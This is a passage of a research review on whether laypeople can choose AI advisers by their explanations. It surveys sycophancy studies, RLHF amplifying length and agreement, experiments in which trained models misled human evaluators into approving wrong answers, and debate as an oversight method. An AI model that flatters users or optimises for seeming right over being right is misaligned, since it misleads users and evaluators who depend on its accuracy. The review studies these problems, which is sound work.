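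Each participant talked to only one persona, so the study cannot show whether people would prefer the less accurate assistant if they had the choice. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on the standard tests, while the conversations concerned matters of opinion, where an assistant had little opportunity to show that it was more accurate. They also did not vary agreement and tone separately, so participants may have objected to how the persona disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. The study does show that the instructions that made the model stick to correct answers also made it less popular in a debate.

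In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one persona. The objective persona's critical feedback did not produce detectably better emails, at least as graded by an AI system. Short complaint emails may have been too easy to write for better criticism to help much.

### When flattery stops working

Naveed and Fain also found evidence that more flattery does not always earn more approval. Neither sycophantic persona received significantly higher ratings than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline was already very agreeable, agreeing with the user 72 to 80 per cent of the time on three sets of questions in which the user stated a view (50 per cent would have been neutral). Its satisfaction rating of 4.41 out of 5 also left little room for improvement. With only about 50 people for each persona, the study could have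 missed a small difference.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that strong flattery can reduce trust. They wrote replies to workplace and personal conflicts at five levels of validation. Critical replies questioned the user's view, neutral ones took no side, and affirmative ones offered limited, polite support. Sycophantic replies took the user's side with praise, and hyper-sycophantic ones glorified the user. About 500 people rated the workplace replies, and about 500 others rated the personal ones.

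Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell at the two most flattering levels. The fall was clearest in conflicts at work and disagreements about tasks. Ratings of warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but in personal conflicts about relationships they rose again at the most flattering level. People may welcome strong support when they are hurt but distrust it in a dispute about a project plan.

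These results can be reconciled with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared supportive replies only with disapproving ones. If approval rises and then falls as replies become more supportive, an AI that takes the user's side can easily get higher ratings than one that condemns her, while a neutral or mildly supportive AI might get higher ratings than either. Naveed and Fain's objective persona may have been at a level of support where approval was still rising, and their baseline near the peak. Their hard-sycophantic persona fits this explanation less well, since its ratings did not drop noticeably below the baseline's.

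Yu and Rau's questions could account for that difference. After each reply, participants rated whether the AI was just telling them what they wanted to hear, whether its praise felt exaggerated and whether it would have agreed even if they had been clearly in the wrong, as well as how much they trusted it. The questions about flattery would make almost anyone suspicious of it. Participants were also reading prepared replies to someone else's conflict, while Naveed and Fain's participants were defending their own opinions and weren't prompted to doubt the AI.

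Yu and Rau also had ten AI models reply to real conflicts and then score the replies for sycophancy. The average scores were mostly low to moderate. If human readers would judge the replies similarly, the AI systems people ordinarily use seldom flatter heavily enough to put users off.

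## How training on human ratings changes the cues

Raters' past preferences partly determine how long, confident, neatly formatted and agreeable an AI system's answers are. Most of the studies described so far took those features as given and measured how people reacted to them. But developers use people's reactions to train the next model, so a cue that was fairly reliable when raters began to reward it may be less reliable for later users.

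### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons. They then train the AI system to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely, so later users see more of whatever raises the score. Nobody has to check whether an answer is true. Accuracy improves only to the extent that raters notice it and the reward model's scores reflect what they noticed.

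A slight preference among raters can turn into a strong habit in the model. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula that arenas use, so the difference between two answers' scores gives the odds that a rater will prefer one to the other. To stop the AI model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, developers also penalise it for moving away from the way it wrote before. The strength of the penalty is λ (lambda). If training fully reached its goal, then for any two answers to the same question

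new odds = old odds × e^((score_1 − score_2) / λ)

where the odds are how many times the model gives the first answer for each time it gives the second. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a long answer or a short one, and raters prefer the long one 56 per cent of the time. That was roughly the advantage of a one-standard-deviation difference in length on Chatbot Arena in 2024. The scores then differ by about 0.24. With λ at 0.04, the model would end up giving the long answer about 400 times for each short one. With a penalty three times as strong, it would still do so about 7 times. Training usually stops short of this limit, but the formula shows how a model can become far more long-winded than its raters ever asked for.

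Sharma and colleagues found that raters favoured answers matching the user's views, which suggests one source of sycophancy. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether an increase in sycophancy comes from the learned scores, the optimisation method or the two together.

### Why a cheap signal stops being informative

Economists have a theory of when a visible feature reveals a hidden quality. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who can't see how able an applicant is but can see whether she has a degree. Even a degree that teaches nothing useful can reveal ability, provided that able people find it easier to earn. The signal separates the two groups when

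cost to the able < benefit of the signal < cost to the less able

Before chatbots, an accountant might have needed twenty minutes to write a detailed page on depreciation and home sales. Someone who knew no tax law might have needed two days to write a page that looked as good. If winning a client was worth a few hours' work, only the accountant would write one, so the client could take the page as a sign that its writer knew tax law, even without understanding it. A language model can write such a page in seconds, whether or not it states the rule correctly. Advisers who know the rule and advisers who don't can now both produce the page with far less work than a client is worth, so it no longer helps the client tell them apart.

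A cue can become less informative without any fall in the system's accuracy. Suppose a system gives a detailed explanation with 70 per cent of its right answers and 35 per cent of its wrong ones. A reader who initially thinks an answer is 50 per cent likely to be right should raise her estimate to 67 per cent when she sees a detailed explanation. If training leads the system to give one with 95 per cent of both right and wrong answers, her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Brewer makes a similar point about demeanour in a lucrative market, but here nobody has to coach the system to seem knowledgeable, because raters can unintentionally train it to do so by choosing the answers they like.

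### Length and reward in 2023

An early experiment shows that a reward model can rely heavily on a single cue, the length of an answer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons of answers to open questions, upvotes on technical forum answers, and artificially generated preferences between chat replies. Answers grew longer in all three cases, and on the open questions the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

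To measure how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Within bands, only 2 per cent of the gain remained for the open questions, compared with 27 per cent for the chat replies and 53 per cent for the technical questions, where answers had already been close to the maximum length.

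Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length. Models trained this way did about as well as those trained normally. On the open questions, their answers beat the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent after ordinary training. The judges were AI systems imitating human raters, and they may have favoured length themselves. But length alone doesn't explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model also produced longer text, yet won only 48 per cent of the time. Training for length seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well.

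The reward model for the open questions agreed with human choices on only 61.5 per cent of pairs, but its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation disappeared and agreement with human choices fell to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. Length apparently accounted for much of what this reward model had learned about people's preferences. The models were small and are now old, so the 98 per cent figure can't be assumed to apply to current systems.

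### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained models mislead people, which Singhal and colleagues had not done. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in that time. In the programming task, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

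Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after preference training. The table shows the percentage-point change in their approval rate for all answers, and the share of wrong answers they approved.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
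|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, human ratings of the same task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave barely any more correct answers after training. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly instead, the models became more accurate and approval of wrong answers rose much less, so the problem was what the training rewarded.

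However, the training setup made accuracy unusually hard to learn. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the passages short. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received any of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

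The critics reran the reading task with the reward from Chatbot Arena, giving the full passages to a newer model and to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas in their rerun of the original setup it had fallen. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments.

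Chandna and colleagues argue convincingly that the original figures exaggerate the effect of ordinary training, since a developer would normally let a model see the text it has to answer questions about. But the faulty setup resembles training in which raters score answers on subjects they can't check. In both cases, the reward contains little information about the truth, and a model can still gain by seeming right. The human results are evidence of what can happen under those conditions, but not of how common those conditions are.

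### Retraining models to be warm

A change of style can also affect accuracy directly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested the effect of warmth, meaning language that makes a system seem friendly and well-intentioned. They retrained five models (Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) on about 1,600 real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies in a warmer style with the same content. They did not use human ratings, so the experiment tests how warmth affects accuracy, not whether raters cause the warmth.

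On ordinary questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Overall, the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm such beliefs.

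The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points for the increase in errors, which is higher than the average for ordinary questions. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), gives this as 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, which is a different quantity. If a model's error rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the increase is 10 percentage points, but the model makes twice as many mistakes. Relative to the original error rates, the average increase across the four tests was about 60 per cent, so the press release understates the effect.

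The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes. A general loss of ability does not explain them either, since four of the five warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

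Something about learning to write warmly therefore seems to have caused the errors, although the researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. They suggest, among other explanations, that warmth and candour often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from. Someone choosing between an original model and its retrained version would usually have done worse by picking the warmer one, so warmth had a cue validity below 50 per cent in that comparison.

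### Two releases in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

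The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. Chandna and colleagues consider training on users' reactions importantly different from training on paid annotators' judgements, because users, unlike annotators, may be rating advice about their own quarrels.

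Earlier the same month, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score on LMArena, where one of them had ranked second. That score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version it released for download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preferences. In an early analysis, LMArena found that style and tone had been an important factor. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

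The fall of some 30 places shows that a company could offer voters one model and the public another with the same family name. Someone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank would have relied on votes for a version she could not use. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to style, because the two versions may also have differed in how useful their answers were.

### When the judge is also an AI system

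Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have AI models compare answers instead, to test new systems and to provide rewards in training. This does not necessarily remove the influence of style. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain prose, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. Four of the models preferred the formatted answer between 73 and 97 per cent of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53 per cent of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred it 57 per cent of the time on average.

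With only 30 pairs, chance could move the human figure by nearly 20 points in either direction, so it could explain the gap at 73 per cent but not the one at 97. The four judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all since replaced. The Gemini and Llama models favoured padded answers over concise ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the concise ones. If newer judges have similar preferences, training on their verdicts could produce a model that uses more formatting than human raters would have encouraged.

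### Training that rewards being right

Developers also train models on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests. A wrong answer earns no reward on these tasks, however fluent it is. In Spence's terms, passing a thorough set of tests is a costly signal, because it is hard to do without solving the problem. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment used only the two easiest tests, so it was much easier to earn.

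Rewarding correctness may do little to improve how answers read. When Wen and colleagues did this in the reading task, the model chose the right answer more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A person comparing the two trained models by their explanations could have preferred the less accurate one. Correctness is also harder to reward in everyday advice. The woman's tax question has a correct answer, but the developer would need a reliable way to know it and to check that the reply mentioned the depreciation.

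Companies have also begun to test for sycophancy. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add such tests to its launch checks, and Anthropic has reported its own results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. How models rank can depend on the test. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, describe two studies that ranked models differently because they applied pressure in different ways. Their review runs to 1 October 2026 and covers releases as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

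The most recent detailed evidence comes from *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026), which covers seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but none of the September releases. The researchers wrote requests in five languages, posing as students who wanted search terms or study resources and professors who wanted academic papers, and included a false statement about the subject in each. The models objected to the statement in some way in 65 per cent of their replies. They often objected more readily when a user asked directly whether it was true, so they had failed to mention some errors they could recognise. They were also less likely to object when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend.

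Even when a model objected, it often did so indirectly, for instance by calling a false statement an oversimplification. About 29 per cent of all replies, and 60 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, mixed objections with praise or confirmation. A test that only counts objections would record many of these replies as successes.

To find out whether readers noticed, the researchers showed 300 people real replies to such requests and asked them to rate the false statements before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly called the statement wrong reliably changed people's minds. Even after those replies, only 47 per cent of ratings in English and 44 per cent in German described the statement as inaccurate. Chinese speakers reliably changed their minds only after replies that combined affirmation with an indirect objection. This difference between languages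 could be due to chance, because the 300 people were spread across three languages and four kinds of reply.

The participants were asked to pick out useful search terms, so they had little reason to look for a correction, but a student making the same request would also have little reason to look for one. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and the objection took up only two or three of them.

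## Whether explanations and opposing arguments help lay judges

A reader who overlooks a brief objection in a long reply might do better by asking for the reasoning directly. The woman with the tax return could ask each chatbot to explain why its answer is right, or she could have the two chatbots argue with each other. She could see anything like Goldman's dialectical superiority only if they argued, because a chatbot that explains its own answer has no opponent's evidence to respond to.

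### One system explaining its own answer

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared AI explanations with search results. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, a third saw a short GPT-3.5 explanation of why the claim was true or false, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

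GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the study is still useful because it separates the claims the model got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the percentage of claims participants judged correctly.

| What participants saw | Claims the AI got right | Claims the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| One explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87 | 43 |
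| Explanations for both verdicts | 73 | 56 |

Across all the claims, people given one explanation were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people given the paragraphs and 59 per cent for people given neither. They took about one minute per claim, while people reading the paragraphs took two and a half. But people given a wrong explanation did much worse than people given no help. GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time, so a participant who accepted all of them would have scored slightly higher than the explanation group's average.

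Some participants did catch mistakes, most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation had him dying in Massachusetts and buried in the Bronx. A reader can notice that contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. The wrong answer about the house sale can't be caught this way because it is consistent.

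Si and colleagues did not show anyone a verdict without reasons, so their participants may have been trusting the verdict more than the reasons. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with and without explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They gave 320 people a table of facts about a person and GPT-4o's prediction of either whether the person's income was above a certain level or whether a student would pass a course. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

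None of the explanations made people more accurate. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its predictions, and an unplanned analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style did not clearly increase reliance, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing. The neutral explanations had a similar effect to the longer ones that Steyvers and colleagues tested.

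GPT-4o's explanations in that experiment supported its own predictions. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. This result may not extend to ordinary mistakes, because deceptive explanations can be tailored to sound convincing, whereas explanations that are simply mistaken have not been tailored in this way. If the result did hold generally, finding an explanation convincing would be a slight reason to doubt it, since false explanations would convince readers more often than true ones.

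Explanations could still help people predict what a system will do next, which matters when choosing an adviser for future use. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to guess its answer to a related question. When the volunteers could read GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or around 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the next answer.

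With so few volunteers, neither average is precise, but confidence rose far more than accuracy did. However, the result concerns what GPT-4 would answer, not whether its answers were true.

### Explanations for both verdicts

Si and colleagues gave some participants a single explanation and others explanations on both sides. On claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, participants who saw both sides were correct 56 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who saw one explanation. On claims it got right, their accuracy was lower, at 73 per cent compared with 87. Participants who saw both sides had to decide between the explanations and could not simply accept a single verdict.

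Participants most often chose the side that seemed more convincing. In about a quarter of cases, however, they noticed that both explanations reached the same verdict, because GPT-3.5 had sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side. They would not get this useful clue from a model that can argue fluently for anything.

Whether a second explanation is worth having depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of claims that it gets right, the figures in the table predict that readers will be correct this often:

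one explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

two explanations: 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

Readers do equally well with one explanation or two when the system is right 60% of the time. They do better with one if it is right more often than that, and with two if it is right less often. This is a rough guide, because each group had only 16 people and readers might become more suspicious of a system that was often wrong.

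A typical chatbot today is probably right about far more than 60 per cent of everyday questions, so someone who consults only one may do worse by asking it to argue both sides. But the woman with the tax return has two chatbots that contradict each other. At most one of them is right, and if she has no reason to favour either, each has at best an even chance. On these figures, she is likely to benefit from reading both arguments.

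Opposing explanations can also show a lay judge what to look up. One claim in the study was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. In the explanation for the claim, he was again third, and in the one against it, he was fifth. A reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell which was correct, but she could see that the explanations disagreed only about his rank, which she could check in a public record.

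### Debates in front of human judges

In that study, neither explanation replied to the other. Debaters do reply to each other, and AI safety researchers have tested debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A judge reads a debate in which each side defends one of two possible answers, then chooses an answer. For comparison, other judges question a single adviser, who defends the right answer half of the time and the wrong one the other half. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer has the same kind of exchange as these other judges, though the chatbot is presumably not defending a wrong answer half of the time.

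Three experiments with human judges used quite different people:

- Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had 19 people at New York University take turns as judges and debaters. Twelve of them belonged to the university's debating team.
- Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, trained 30 paid judges and kept 21, whom they selected for their agreement with one another and the quality of their reasons.
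- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online who had no expertise in the subjects. Some of them judged in groups.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. In the first two studies, the questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges could not see.

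| Study and debaters | Hidden from the judge | Debate | Single adviser | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | Story | 84 | 74 | About 50 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Story | 78 | 80 | About 50 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Story | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 57.6 | 48.8 | 41.3 before debate, 51.3 before single adviser |

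Michael and colleagues had no comparison group without an adviser, but before the sessions began, their judges nearly always rated the two answers about equally likely to be correct. Carro and colleagues asked the same people before and after.

When the debaters were people, judges were right ten percentage points more often with a debate than with one adviser. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of all the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence from an adviser who was hiding it. In a debate, the opponent could present that evidence.

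Debates argued by GPT-4 gave judges no such advantage, partly because it was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. When it was the only adviser, judges were correct 87 per cent of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74 per cent if it defended the right one. It also repeated itself and seldom responded to its opponent's points. A user who pastes two systems' answers back and forth gains little if each system only restates its own. Models have become much better at arguing since 2023, which should make debates between them more useful but relying on a single model's advice more dangerous.

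Michael and colleagues attributed only 8 per cent of judges' mistakes in human debates, or about two of them, to rhetoric and style. More often, the judge had missed a clear argument, or the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of cases, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. However, the judges were competitive debaters, who may be harder to impress with a smooth delivery than most chatbot users.

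### What the newest experiment shows

Carro and colleagues recruited judges who were more like ordinary users. The debates covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

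Accuracy rose by 16 points after a debate and fell slightly after a session with a single adviser. These changes may exaggerate the benefit of debate, because the judges in the debate group began ten points lower. They finished only nine points above the judges with one adviser, and with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, that difference could be due to chance. About 127 other people read a debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

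These results suggest that debates help untrained people, but much less than the earlier experiments implied. If the side with the right answer convinces the judge 88 per cent of the time, as it did for Khan and colleagues, then a novice who finds one side convincing has evidence favouring that side by a ratio of 88/12, or about 7 to 1. At 57.6 per cent, the ratio is only about 1.4 to 1.

Judges were right more often when they felt confident after reading a debate. About 61 per cent of all judgements made after a debate were right, compared with 75 per cent of those in which the judge reported at least 85 per cent confidence. Just over a quarter of judgements were that confident. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65 per cent accuracy. Discussing the debate as a group made almost no difference to accuracy.

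The debates also don't help Goldman's novice find out which adviser knows more when both advisers are copies of one model, since the copies have the same knowledge. If one copy argues better, it is probably because the truth is easier to defend. A judge can then learn which answer to accept, but not which system to consult next time.

### Judges with strong opinions

A debate may work differently when the judge has held an opinion for years. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19 and judges who either accepted the scientific consensus or were sceptical of it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, and the benefit was greater for those who accepted the consensus.

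When judges who accepted the consensus were wrong both before and after the session, their confidence increased by 20 per cent with one adviser and by 10 per cent with a debate. A single adviser can therefore make people surer of an existing mistake, which is also a danger of sycophantic chatbots. Sceptical judges changed their minds in much the same way whether they had read a debate or questioned one adviser, so opposing arguments may be least helpful to the people who most need them.

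### Quotations that the judge can trust

The highest scores came from the experiments in which debaters could quote a story that the judge could not read. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it if the words appeared there. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only the marked quotations. In Goldman's terms, this made part of the argument exoteric, because the judge knew for certain that the marked quotations were in the story.

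Accurate quotations can mislead when they leave something out. A chatbot could correctly quote a rule that exempts the profit on a home and omit the next paragraph, on depreciation. An opponent has a strong reason to quote that paragraph. After reading both passages, the woman may be able to settle the matter without judging which system argued better. Debaters can do this while quoting very little. The human debates revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average, less than the sessions with a single adviser did.

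Unchecked quotations can mislead people. Participants in Si and colleagues' study often said they had believed GPT-3.5 because it quoted the Wikipedia passages, even where the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. A user has no software to mark genuine quotations, but she can ask each system for the exact sentence it relies on and the page where it appears, then open the page and search for the sentence.

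Other evidence also suggests that debates help most when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine sets of questions, using AI models as judges in place of people. On every set, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. But they did clearly better with a debate than alone only when the debaters quoted from a text the judges could not see. On mathematics, science and logic questions, which had no such text, the advantage over answering alone was small or absent.

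AI judges may not behave like people. Carro and colleagues, for instance, found that debates helped their human judges but not most of their AI judges. The human results still fit the pattern, because they were much better with a hidden text than without one. Quotations may not fully explain the difference, since the studies also varied in their judges, questions and debaters. Stories also have an advantage because a few sentences can often settle a question about the plot, while a dispute over whether a medical treatment works may depend on dozens of conflicting studies.

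Kenton and colleagues also warn that comparing debate with a single adviser favors debate if the adviser is wrong half of the time, so they let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges believed it equally often whether it had chosen correctly or not. When the same model defended its choice in a debate, judges agreed with it slightly less often when it was right and far less often when it was wrong. Si and colleagues found the same trade-off with people. An opponent is therefore most valuable when the reader has a particular reason to doubt the answer.

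### When both sides have a coach

Levy expected well-prepared debaters to defeat experts every time, and AI systems are well prepared. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 review finding that language models can be as persuasive as people, and an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in conversation. If persuasive skill helped false claims as much as true ones, better debaters would make debates less informative.

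Khan and colleagues tested this by making their systems more persuasive. For each turn, a model wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The second model had not read the story and did not know which answer was right. An AI judge chose the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive, but less often when the researchers made a single adviser more persuasive in the same way.

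Coaching therefore had the effect Guerrero and Levy feared when only one party spoke, and the opposite effect when two equally coached parties could answer each other. Better debaters are also better at exposing falsehoods, and in these debates that seems to have mattered more than any improvement in defending them. The finding is limited because the judge was an AI system and the debaters could use verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues tried the same method on a wider range of questions and found it had little effect on accuracy, although stronger models were somewhat better debaters.

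Equal coaching is also rare outside a laboratory. In the climate dispute that Levy discusses, each side can spend as much on presentation as it can raise. If a user sets a leading model against a weak one, the leading model may win even when it is defending a wrong answer. She could avoid this by having one system argue both sides, or by making the two systems swap sides and checking whether the same answer still wins.

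### Who seems to be speaking

People are influenced by who seems to have written an argument as well as by the argument itself. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people in Nepal should keep to the tradition of fearing snakes because it has long saved lives. Participants first received a short introduction to fallacies, and they needed no knowledge of the subject to spot one.

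Everyone saw the same comments, but the authorship labels differed. On a scale from 1 to 5, fallacious comments scored about 3.4 when labelled as written by a human, with or without help from AI. They scored 2.5 when labelled as written by AI, 2.6 when labelled as written by AI with human help, and 2.4 with no label. Sound comments scored about 3.8 on average, and the label made no significant difference to their scores.

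Participants judged unlabelled comments about as strictly as those with an AI label, but the human label made them more lenient towards bad reasoning. They also finished about three minutes sooner with the human label, which suggests that they read less critically.

Two chatbots would both be labelled as AI, so this leniency should not favour either. It could matter if the woman compared a chatbot's argument about depreciation with her brother-in-law's, or if she read an AI system's argument on a website that attributed it to a tax adviser.

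## What the findings mean for choosing an adviser by its explanations

A verified quotation or a good debate may show the woman with the tax return which chatbot is right about depreciation. Next year she will have other questions, perhaps about a pension or a lease, and will want to know which chatbot to ask. The obvious choice is the one that explained itself better.

The experiments suggest an argument against choosing in this way:

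1. A better explanation is a reason to trust an adviser only if greater expertise is what best explains the difference.
2. In AI systems, confidence, length, formatting and agreement can change without any change in knowledge.
3. Lay judges respond to these features and often cannot set them aside.

A layperson's impression that one system explains itself better is weak evidence that it is the better adviser. This conclusion is about right, but each step in the reasoning behind it goes slightly beyond the evidence, and correcting those steps affects what a layperson should do instead of relying on that impression.

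### What a good explanation is evidence of

Goldman, in describing how a novice infers superior knowledge from superior performance in argument, demands that expertise *best* explain the difference. Taken literally, this demand is too strict. Suppose that when two systems differ in knowledge, the more knowledgeable one gives the more impressive explanation 55 per cent of the time. Habits of style would then account for most of the differences a user sees, so expertise would seldom best explain any one of them. Even so, a user who began with no preference should become 55 per cent confident that the system that impressed her knows more. This is some evidence, but far too little to rely on when she has money at stake.

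Studying an adviser's reasoning seldom helps a layperson judge the advice, as Seger explains in *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*. Suppose a physician outlines a cancer treatment and explains how she chose the drugs, doses and timings. If the explanation is detailed enough to establish that the treatment is right, the patient probably lacks the expertise to recognise that it does. An explanation the patient can follow easily has probably left out much of the necessary detail. Similarly, the woman with the tax return can follow the sentence "the exemption does not cover depreciation", but she cannot tell from it whether some further exception applies to her.

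Seger models the relationship between users and AI systems on the one between novices and human experts. The comparison is useful, but there are usually reasons to trust human experts besides their explanations. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point to peer review, professional incentives to be truthful and penalties for dishonesty. A patient who cannot follow her physician's reasoning still knows that the physician trained for years and could lose her licence. A chatbot user has much less information of this kind, so she is more likely to rely on the explanation.

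Goldman's main proposal was that novices should look for rebuttals. The argument against judging by polish does not refute it, because two chatbot answers written separately contain no rebuttals. The debate experiments come closer to testing the proposal. In the experiment with the most ordinary judges, debate made the judges only modestly better at picking the right answer.

### Whether style and knowledge come apart

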